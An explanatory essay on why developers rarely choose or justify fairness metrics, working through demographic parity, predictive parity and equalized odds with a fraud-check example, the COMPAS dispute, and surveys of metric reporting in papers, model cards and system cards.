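# Why AI developers rarely choose or explain fairness metrics, and what documenting the choice would require

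## What a fairness metric decides, and what it means to justify one

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups of people. The model is usually a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, detain, interview or investigate. They can use fairness metrics to check whether those decisions fall more heavily on one race, sex or age group than on another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces fairness metrics to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

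Several fairness metrics are in common use and each sounds reasonable, but a model can do well on one and badly on another on the same data. The choice of metric therefore partly determines whether the model counts as fair, and developers seldom explain that choice in writing. What the metrics measure is simple arithmetic, and it determines what an explanation would have to cover.

### The common metrics and their formulas

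Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag benefit claims for fraud checks. Each claim is either fraudulent or honest, and the model either flags it or lets it through, which gives four counts. True positives (TP) are fraudulent claims that the model flags, and false positives (FP) are honest claims that it flags. False negatives (FN) are fraudulent claims that it lets through, and true negatives (TN) are honest claims that it lets through. "Positive" means only that a claim has, or seems to have, the outcome the office wants to predict, which in this case is bad for the claimant.

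| Measure | Formula | Meaning in the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / whole group | share of the group whose claims are fraudulent |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / whole group | share of the group whom the model flags |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are correct |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of fraudulent claimants whom the model flags |
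| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of honest claimants whom the model flags |

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, holds when the flag rate is the same in each group. Predictive parity holds when the PPV is the same in each group. Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same, or in symbols when

Pr(flag | group A, outcome) = Pr(flag | group B, outcome)

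for fraudulent and for honest claims alike. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity, which they thought seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages matched. And where two groups really do default at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds always permits one.

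Equalized odds has a practical drawback, though, because it needs a trustworthy record of true outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that demographic parity doesn't require knowing those outcomes, which is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. A fraud office has a trustworthy record only for the claims it has investigated. Undetected fraud and honest claims look alike in its files, so it can't reliably estimate either error rate unless it audits some unflagged claims at random.

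### One model, several verdicts

Two imaginary groups, A and B, have 10,000 claimants each. The base rate of fraud is 10% in A and 5% in B. In both groups the model catches 60% of the fraud, and half of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants (base rate) | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Flags (flag rate) | 1,200 (12%) | 600 (6%) |
| Correct flags (PPV) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
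| Fraud caught (TPR) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Honest claimants flagged (FPR) | 600 of 9,000 (6.7%) | 300 of 9,500 (3.2%) |

The model satisfies predictive parity exactly. It fails demographic parity because it flags 12% of group A and 6% of group B. It also fails equalized odds because, although the true positive rates match, an honest claimant in A has a 6.7% chance of a needless check, against 3.2% in B. The head of the office could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and an honest claimant in A could truthfully say that she is about twice as likely to face an investigator as an honest claimant in B. Both claims are true of the same 900 wrong flags because the PPV compares them with all flags, while the false positive rate compares them with all honest claimants.

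*Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani for people who work on public policy, also compares the number of people wrongly affected (600 against 300 here) and that number as a share of the whole group (6% against 3%). In its deliberately extreme example, 1% of each group's members are wrongly in jail and 10% of each group's prisoners are innocent, so the two groups are equal on both measures. But in one group everyone outside jail is guilty, so all ten of its innocent members are in jail and the false positive rate is 100%. In the other group everyone outside jail is innocent, and the rate is 1.1%.

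### Why the metrics conflict

Careless design does not explain the unequal error rates in the fraud example. They follow from the base rates. A share PPV of the flags is correct and the remaining share, 1 − PPV, is wrong, so

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

In a group of N people the model catches N × p × TPR frauds, and the group has N × (1 − p) honest members. Substitute the first quantity for TP, divide by the second, and N drops out:

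FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

With a PPV of one half, the middle factor is 1. The formula gives 0.10/0.90 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group A and 0.05/0.95 × 0.6, or 3.2%, for group B. Only the term p/(1 − p) differs between them. The flag rate, p × TPR/PPV, also differs, at 12% for group A and 6% for group B.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this formula to show that a model with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (1 − TPR) when base rates differ. The exceptions, such as a model that never makes a mistake, are of little practical use.

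The office could still ask for a different model. The table compares the original with three alternatives, listing the figure for A before the figure for B.

| | Flag rate | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12% / 6% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 6.7% / 3.2% |
| Fewer flags in A | 5.7% / 6% | 50% / 50% | 28% / 60% | 3.2% / 3.2% |
| More flags in B | 12% / 9.3% | 50% / 32% | 60% / 60% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
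| 900 flags in each group | 9% / 9% | 50% / 50% | 45% / 90% | 5.0% / 4.7% |

Flagging fewer people in A equalizes the false positive rates and preserves predictive parity, but the office misses 316 frauds it would otherwise have caught. Flagging more people in B achieves equalized odds by sending investigators to 333 more honest people in B, which helps nobody in A. Flagging 900 people in each group leaves the totals unchanged at 1,800 checks, 900 frauds caught and 900 honest people bothered. However, 150 needless checks move from A to B, and a fraudster in B becomes twice as likely to be caught as one in A. These figures give a rough idea of the tradeoffs, though a real model might not reach all of them. For example, catching 90% of the fraud in B with half the flags correct would take a much more accurate model than the original.

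None of the four versions satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and no useful model could when base rates differ. A group's flag rate is the share flagged correctly plus the share flagged wrongly, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their flag rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model flags honest people at the same rate as fraudsters, which would make it worthless. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result and urge organisations to check for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity.

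The same conflict arises for the many models that produce a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in that group with a score of 30% have the outcome. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. They proved that all three conditions can hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and can hold approximately only when one of those is approximately true. The result applies whether a computer or a panel of officials assigns the scores.

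In a more general treatment, Smola and Smola sort the traditional criteria for scores into three families, which correspond roughly to demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. They prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of them. The last row of the table, with equal flag rates and equal PPVs, is consistent with this result because the calibration family also requires that the absence of a flag mean the same in both groups. Among the people that model does not flag, 6% in A and about 0.5% in B are committing fraud. Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite list of criteria never certifies a model as fair, because some further criterion fails whenever the groups' data differ. A developer therefore cannot avoid choosing by testing more criteria. Approximate fairness is still possible, but it reduces predictive power, and the loss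 grows with the gap in base rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became a public controversy in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and courts in Broward County, Florida, used it in deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method paper for an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores with new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

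Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, answered that its score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for either group. In ProPublica's own counts, the label was correct for 63% of the black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants. Chouldechova then explained how both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because of that difference, a score that satisfied predictive parity had to have some imbalance in its error rates.

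Unequal base rates account for only part of the gap. With ProPublica's counts in the formula, they multiply the false positive rate of black defendants by about 1.6 relative to that of white defendants. Black defendants' higher true positive rate, 72% against 52%, multiplies the ratio by a further 1.4, and their slightly higher PPV reduces it somewhat, giving the near-doubling that ProPublica reported.

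The data also contained a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its case. A deeper problem is that "reoffending" here meant a new arrest. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that arrests are a biased measure of crime where the police watch some groups more closely than others. In that case, the base rates at the centre of the dispute partly reflect policing.

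### How the framing of an outcome changes the number

A developer who has chosen demographic parity must still decide whether to compare the rates at which groups are flagged or the rates at which they are let through. In the fraud example, the model flags 12% of A and 6% of B, a ratio of 2 to 1. It lets through 88% of A and 94% of B, a ratio of 0.94 to 1. The same decisions look very unequal by the first ratio and nearly equal by the second.

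The difference matters because a well-known benchmark, the four-fifths rule, uses a ratio. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it, the rule treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from American employment law, where selection means getting the job. If the office treats "no fraud check" as the equivalent of getting the job, its model passes at 0.94. If it compares the rates at which people are flagged, one group's rate is half the other's. The more rarely a model does harm, the less a disparity shows under the favourable framing. A model that flagged 1% of one group and 0.1% of the other, a tenfold difference, would still score 0.99.

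A developer can also subtract one rate from the other instead of dividing. The gap between A and B is 6 percentage points under either framing, which removes the ambiguity but doesn't establish whether 6 points is a lot. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that both methods are in normal use, then presents all of its own definitions as ratios. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the standard practice of computing a single figure and comparing it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths, because it ignores sample size. In a small group, such as older women of one ethnicity, chance alone can produce an apparent violation, while a rigid threshold can miss a real disparity in a large group. Ferrara would replace the threshold with a statistical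 test that accounts for group size.

### Value-laden decisions, and four things that people confuse

A value-laden decision is a choice between reasonable options that differ in their effects on things people care about, whatever the motives behind it. A developer who accepts a software package's default metric without considering ethics has still made a value-laden decision if another reasonable metric would have led to a different model and different people under investigation. The choice of metric matters a great deal in the fraud example, though it matters little where base rates are equal and every metric leads to the same model.

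Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can translate directly into a gap in penalties. If every high-risk defendant receives the maximum penalty and every low-risk defendant the minimum, the average difference in penalty between people in the two groups who would not have reoffended equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that difference is two years, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points would come to about five months. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the theorems support this view because they establish which criteria conflict but not which should be given up. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation on that question.

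Discussions of fairness metrics often conflate measuring a disparity, choosing a metric, justifying the choice and documenting it. Measuring a disparity means computing a number, such as the 3.5-point gap in false positive rates between A and B. Software can compute a dozen such numbers at once without anyone committing to any of them. Choosing a metric means deciding which of those numbers to judge the model by and how large a gap is tolerable. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fairness score, which measures the degree of unfairness, from a fairness criterion, which requires the score to take a particular value.

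Justifying a metric means explaining why it, rather than another metric, suits the decision and the people affected. Popularity and convenience are not enough. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 papers from 2023 and early 2024 that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, a relaxed form of equalized odds that compares only true positive rates, ten used demographic parity, and three used predictive parity. Barr and colleagues note that the popular metrics are easy to calculate, which may help explain why researchers use them but has no bearing on whether they suit a fraud office.

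A justification has to cite facts about the case. The office might argue that it should compare false positive rates because a check suspends a claimant's payments for several weeks, which means honest claimants have the most to lose. It might add that random audits give it a fair estimate of those rates, and that predictive parity would have left the gap between 6.7% and 3.2% in place. A critic could object that if most of the known fraud comes from past investigations that concentrated on group A, the false positive rates reflect that focus, and demographic parity may be the safer comparison. The argument would also change with the use of the model. Rodolfa and colleagues advise more attention to false positives when an intervention punishes people and to false negatives when it helps them, so a model that selected families for food aid would need a different justification. They expect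 the choice to involve subjective judgement even then.

Documenting the choice means recording the metric, the reasons for it, the alternatives the developer rejected, and who decided. A developer may justify its choice carefully in a meeting but keep no minutes. It may also publish a table of false positive rates by group without explaining why it chose that metric. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* adds that studies reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. Outsiders have only the written record, so if it gives no reasons, they cannot tell whether the developer had none or did not write them down.

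## How often fairness metrics are reported and justified

Several research teams have counted how often fairness metrics are mentioned or explained, either in research papers or in the documents that developers publish with their models. Only the first count below measures justification directly. The others mostly measure whether a document mentions fairness, bias or risk at all, which is a much lower standard.

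### Papers about fairness

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed peer-reviewed articles that tested the fairness of a predictive algorithm on real-world data. They searched three databases for articles published between January 2015 and March 2025 whose title, abstract or keywords contained terms for bias, fairness, algorithms and assessment. The search returned 3,563 different articles, and three rounds of screening reduced them to 329. Another 17 contained no fairness analysis, mostly because they used "bias" in another sense, such as the gap between predicted and actual averages. The remaining 312 articles came from fields including health care, criminal justice, education and social work.

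For each article, Putman and colleagues recorded what the authors offered in support of their metrics.

| Support for the metric | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of earlier work that used it, without evidence that it suited this case | 235 | 75.3% |
| An explanation without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that the metric was valid | 15 | 4.8% |
| Replication of an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |

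The rows add up to 293 articles. The other 19 probably belong to the coding scheme's category for articles with no explanation.

An article on fraud checks would fall into the first row if it reported equalized odds and gave no reason except that earlier studies had used the metric. It would move to the second row if it added that false positives matter most because a check suspends a claimant's payments. It would reach the third row if it also gave evidence, such as data on how long honest claimants go without money.

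Of the 312 articles, 47 (15%) justified their metrics if an explanation without evidence counts, and 15 (5%) did if evidence is required. Both figures may be too high, because a full justification also explains why a metric was chosen over the alternatives, and the coding did not cover that.

Citing a metric's earlier use can make sense in research. Nearly half of the articles (152) proposed a new way of measuring or improving fairness, and 275 compared one algorithm with another. Researchers who want to show that a new technique beats an old one have to test both on the same metric, and the metric from the older paper is the obvious choice. But using a metric for that comparison doesn't show that it suits a welfare office's fraud checks. Putman and colleagues are most critical of researchers who skip the justification and then claim to have improved fairness.

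In 265 articles (85%), the same authors explained how their metrics worked with a formula, a written interpretation or both. They explained far less often why those metrics were appropriate.

The 312 articles contained 144 mathematically distinct metrics. Sixty of these came from the counts of true and false positives and negatives and made up 80% of all uses. Only 19 metrics appeared at least ten times, and 28 articles proposed a new one. The median article used three. With so many metrics in use, a reader who learns only that a team "tested for fairness" knows very little about what the team measured.

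Putman and colleagues separately coded whether authors had justified their overall approach to analysing fairness, and 118 articles (38%) met the standard. Forty-eight offered evidence from the setting, 43 named an ethical, philosophical or theoretical framework, and smaller numbers tested against a law or replicated earlier work. Another 187 articles offered partial support, 155 of them again by citing earlier analyses. The 38% and the 4.8% reflect different standards, since naming a theory could justify an approach, but for a metric it would count only as an explanation without evidence. Authors could also justify an approach without justifying a metric. A commitment to equal opportunity, for example, doesn't settle whether to compare true positive rates or false positive rates.

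Most articles (254, or 81%) treated fairness as simply the absence of a measured difference between groups or individuals. Two articles involved people who use the algorithm, and none involved the people it is applied to. Putman and colleagues praise two studies as exceptions to the general pattern. Gerchick and colleagues engaged closely with the setting of an algorithm that predicts child neglect, and Imai and colleagues developed a fairness measure specifically for pretrial risk assessments.

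The survey's search required fairness terms, so almost all the papers in its sample were by researchers already concerned with fairness. Even at their peak in 2024, such papers made up fewer than 50 of every 100,000 articles on predictive algorithms. Most articles on predictive algorithms never mention fairness, so the share that justify a fairness metric must be far below 5%. The survey's relevance to working developers is less clear. A researcher testing a method on an old dataset has little need to defend the metric outside the field, but a bank or welfare office may have to answer to customers, claimants and courts.

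### Clinical prediction papers

In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for fairness metrics in prominent papers on predicting disease, whether or not the papers' authors had shown any interest in fairness. In November 2023 they searched Google Scholar for models that predict cardiovascular disease and models that predict severe illness or death from COVID-19. From the first 1,000 results for each disease, they kept papers from journals with an impact factor above 5. Cardiovascular papers also needed more than 100 citations, COVID-19 papers from 2021 more than 50, and newer COVID-19 papers more than 10. This left 23 cardiovascular papers and 22 COVID-19 papers.

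None of the 45 papers reported a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues had expected COVID-19 research to do better because it began after fairness metrics had become well known, but it did not. Data on race or ethnicity appeared in 24 papers, and 33 used sex as a predictor, so most teams could at least have compared results for men and women.

The count of zero is harder to interpret because Rountree and colleagues found it "somewhat common" for authors to compare a model's performance across groups, for instance by calculating the area under the curve (AUC) separately for each sex. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. If a fairness metric is any measure that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups, the gap in AUC between men and women is one. *Critical appraisal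 of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) lists this comparison as "AUROC parity". But the six metrics that Rountree and colleagues define, including equalized odds and demographic parity, all compare yes-or-no decisions.

On the broader definition, some of the 45 papers measured a disparity between groups, but they rarely discussed what it meant for fairness. Overall, the papers left out the choice of a standard, and the reasons for it, more often than the measurement itself.

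The sample is also limited to two diseases, and its threshold of 100 citations favours older papers, some published before fairness metrics were widely known. Practice may have changed since 2023.

Matos and colleagues reviewed the fairness metrics that exist for clinical prediction. They searched five databases for work from 2014 to October 2024, followed up the references, and extracted 63 metrics from 42 studies. All but two of the metrics compare groups rather than individuals. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures a model's clinical usefulness to each group. The review cannot show how often developers report fairness metrics, because it excluded studies that did not propose or define one, but it gives an idea of how many options a hospital's developers face.

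### Models on Hugging Face

Many of the models in research papers are never used outside research. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models for others to download and use. They usually include a model card, a short document that describes the model's uses, test results and limits. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 study of open-source software (OSS), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected the site's public records in June 2024 and identified 456,545 projects that were ready for use.

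The site's template for model cards includes a section headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Chakraborti and colleagues used a program to check whether developers had filled it in. Some software tools automatically fill the section with stock phrases such as "More information needed", so the researchers removed those phrases before counting. Developers had documented risks in about 10,000 projects (2.2%) and reported an evaluation of any kind in 15.9%.

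Most of what falls within that 2.2% need not involve a fairness metric. A warning that a chatbot sometimes invents facts would count. The figure would also miss error rates by group that a developer might publish in the card's evaluation section or in a separate paper. Many of the projects have little use for a fairness metric. The site hosts game-playing models as well as models that process text about people. Individuals rather than organisations contributed 88% of the projects, and only about 5% of projects had been used in any application. An empty card matters much less for a hobbyist's experiment than for a model that screens tenants.

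Chakraborti and colleagues then asked whether developers who test more also disclose more. Of the 7,092 projects with known model and training data sizes, 7.9% documented risks. After adjusting for features such as team size and popularity, they found that the odds of risk documentation were about 2.5 times as high for projects that also reported an evaluation. Testing may reveal risks worth reporting, or conscientious developers may simply fill in more of the template.

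Better-performing models, by contrast, were less likely to document risks. Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard that ranked language models by their average accuracy on six tests, and 789 of the projects took part. Among these, each one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation. For a model at the group's average rate of 8.7%, that would be a drop to about 4.3%. Company models in this group were also less likely to have risk documentation, so inexperienced hobbyists can't account for the whole problem.

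The leaderboard result is tentative because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation and the analysis used 24 predictors, leaving about three documented cases per predictor. The result also doesn't establish that competition causes developers to neglect risks, since developers who care mainly about rankings may have documented risks poorly before they entered.

### Reports from large developers

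In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected the first-party reports that developers published when releasing 186 foundation models, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots and image generators. Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including privacy and environmental impact. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned the topic only vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result in context.

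Two of the topics are relevant to fairness metrics. "Bias" covers stereotypes and harmful associations in a model's output. "Disparate performance" covers differences in how well a model works for different groups, which is closer to comparing error rates between claimants. Across all 186 models, the quarterly scores average 0.70 for bias and 0.72 for disparate performance, both below the score for a vague mention.

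The table gives the average bias score for each quarter since 2022, with the number of models in brackets. The annual figures weight each quarter by its number of models.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.00 (1) | 1.40 (5) | 1.50 (4) | 0.43 (7) | 0.94 (17) |
| 2023 | 1.50 (4) | 0.55 (11) | 1.00 (12) | 0.82 (11) | 0.87 (38) |
| 2024 | 0.94 (18) | 0.87 (15) | 0.23 (22) | 0.42 (19) | 0.58 (74) |
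| 2025 | 0.57 (14) | 0.32 (22) | 1.09 (11) | | 0.57 (47) |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less on bias than they used to, though the trend looks less steady in their own figures. Scores were low from mid-2024 to mid-2025, but the third quarter of 2025 had the highest average since early 2023. The average for 2025 up to that point was almost the same as for 2024.

The rise may not mean much either, because it rests on 11 models. Fully detailed reports for four models and nothing for the other seven would be enough to average 1.09. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter, and their scores vary widely. Google averaged 2.0 for bias across 15 models, the highest of any developer with more than one model in the sample. OpenAI averaged 1.5, Anthropic 1.2 and Mistral 0.3, while Alibaba scored zero on all ten of its models. A quarter with several releases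 from Alibaba will look worse than one with several from Google, even if neither company changes how it reports.

Comparing a company's newer reports with its older ones avoids this problem and gives stronger evidence of a decline. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues observed similar trends at Google and Anthropic. For disparate performance, the annual average fell from 0.94 in 2022, a year with only 17 models, to 0.61 in 2023. It was 0.74 in 2024 and 0.68 in the first three quarters of 2025, so unlike the average for bias, it has not declined since 2023.

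Third-party evaluators gave much more detail than developers did. Across all topics, their evaluations scored an average of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for first-party ones. Part of the difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues assembled the samples. They searched for third-party evaluations, so a university that never tested a model isn't in the data, whereas a developer that released a model without testing it gets a zero. The comparison is therefore better evidence that third parties describe their tests carefully than that they test most models.

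A high score is also weak evidence that a developer justified its choice of metric. Reuel and colleagues assessed whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but deliberately did not assess whether the evaluation was sound. A developer could earn a 3 by thoroughly describing an unsuitable test without explaining why it chose that test.

### Bias tests in current system cards

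Large developers now publish many of their test results in system cards, which are much longer than the typical model card. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has more than 200 pages, and about seven of them cover bias and integrity. Those pages contain three evaluations: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and election integrity. Anthropic lists the same three in its card for Claude Sonnet 5.

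The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering consists of short passages about people from different social groups, each followed by a question. Some passages don't contain the answer. A model scores as biased if it picks one of the people anyway and tends to pick whoever fits a stereotype. Political even-handedness concerns viewpoints instead of people. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes it as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". The aim is for the model to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

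That post partly justifies the measure by explaining what Anthropic wants it to capture. The summary at the front of the September card lists "bias and integrity" as an area of testing but gives no bias results and no reason for the choice of tests. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons in much more detail.

The even-handedness scores also show how much can depend on a definition. Fortune (2025) reported that in the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model graded the answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them was polite and neutral but did not engage with the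 request. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts an evasive answer as even-handed, which is a question about what fairness requires.

OpenAI has also described its approach to political bias in a separate report, "Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs", which Fox News obtained. In it, OpenAI set out an automated system for measuring this bias and said that its GPT-5 models showed less of it than earlier ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed the most important things to know about the model's safety, starting with its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Readers who want either company's reasoning behind a bias test may have to look beyond its main safety document.

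A welfare office could not learn from any of these tests whether a chatbot would check claims fairly. A general-purpose model has no flag rate or false positive rate until somebody uses it to sort people. A developer can look for stereotypes in advance, but an office that uses the model to choose claims for investigation would have to compare error rates among its own claimants and explain its choice of metric. Reuel and colleagues limited their study to foundation models partly for this reason, noting that testing a finished application requires knowledge of its setting, which the model's developer often lacks.

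### Products in use

Researchers have the least evidence about the systems where a fairness metric matters most. Papers and model cards are public, so researchers can collect hundreds of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the models that hospitals, employers and welfare offices use, and a vendor may share its documentation only with its customers. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software, but counts of those audits measure compliance with a law, so researchers can learn little from them about what developers would disclose voluntarily.

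Outsiders sometimes have to discover a disparity for themselves. Matos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that predicted the future health needs of patients in the United States. The model used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their costs understated how ill they were, and the model underestimated their needs compared with those of white patients.

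This case also shows why naming a metric is not enough. A developer who treated recorded costs as the true outcome could have compared error rates between black and white patients and found little wrong. A useful record would have to state what the developer counted as the outcome and why that was a fair measure of need. None of the surveys above checked specifically for this information.

### What a missing explanation reveals

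When a document gives no reason for a metric, readers have no rationale to dispute, but the omission is weak evidence about what the developers were thinking. Some of the clinical papers compare groups without using the word "fairness". Developers may think about bias but prefer not to publicise it, as one told Reuel and colleagues in an interview. The reasoning may also be in another document, as with Anthropic's account of even-handedness.

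In the articles that Putman and colleagues reviewed, about 15% of authors gave an explanation or evidence for their metrics. We can't infer from this how many had reasons, because some may not have written them down. If everyone who had reasons wrote them down, only 15% had any, but if only one in five of those with reasons did, 75% had them.

Researchers who write an article about fairness have chosen the subject, have several pages to discuss it, and face reviewers who may ask about it. If they explain a metric's formula but not why they picked it, they may well not have thought much about the choice. A missing explanation on a model card is weaker evidence of this, because the card may be one of many tasks on release day and nobody may check it.

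A developer can mislead readers by computing a dozen metrics and publishing only the three on which its model did well, a practice that Putman and colleagues call fairness washing. That developer would look more open than one that carefully debated which metric to use but published nothing. Telling these two developers apart requires evidence from inside their teams, such as interviews, internal records or observation of people at work.

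## The explanation from missing guidance, data and time

Developers may fail to choose or explain a fairness metric because they lack the guidance, data or time to do it well. Suppose a small team is building the welfare office's fraud model. The team has dozens of metrics to choose from and no agreed way to pick one. The office doesn't record claimants' ethnicity, the smallest groups contain only a few known frauds, nobody on the team has studied ethics, and the model is due in three weeks. Even a conscientious team might compute whatever metrics its software offers and not explain why. If so, better guidance, more data and later deadlines would fix the problem.

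Most of the evidence for this view comes from interviews with practitioners who build, test or manage AI products. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of commercial teams. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 from a wider range of workplaces. Most interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics. Some had searched the research literature and found nothing that fitted their product. One said that developers had a checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. Of the roughly 70 survey respondents asked, only 23% said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had fairness metrics.

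Many of the interviewees cared about fairness, and they often worked on it in their own time. Holstein and colleagues had approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias. If even these people had no metric to use, caring about fairness was not enough to give them one.

### Many metrics and little guidance

Developers can compute fairness metrics with free software toolkits. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, counted 16 metrics in Microsoft's Fairlearn and 45 in IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran 30 metrics on seven datasets and found that the metrics often gave conflicting results about whether a model was biased. The 26 that measure bias in a model's predictions fell into seven clusters of similar metrics, so a developer could test one from each cluster and ignore the rest. But they advise developers to decide first what type of fairness is desirable,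 which is the step where developers need the most help.

*RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022) describes this problem for teams that build recommendation systems. Each metric has its own settings and thresholds, and a team without time to study them may feel rushed to "just choose one" and get started. A music service also has to consider both musicians, who want exposure, and listeners, who want songs they like, and fairness to one group can conflict with fairness to the other. Teams can rarely check recommendations against a correct answer, as they can when predicting whether a claim is fraudulent.

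Research on practitioners has not provided the missing guidance. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that Holstein's study and a later one with 18 practitioners described practitioners' views without guiding them to suitable metrics. Decision trees for choosing a metric exist, but Smith and Beattie object that a well-known one assumes knowledge of policy and ethics jargon.

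### Missing data on group membership

Every metric in the fraud example compares groups, so the office can't compute any of them without knowing who belongs to which group. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, and often used both to look for bias. Outside employment, health care and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One said that people ask about race at every assessment.

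Privacy law is part of the reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on race but not to data on age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law banned collecting such data outright, but their companies generally avoided the risk of collecting it on a large scale. Companies were also wary of guessing a person's race from other information, partly because customers might have a right to see the guess. A data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that the team had built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but then decided not to use it.

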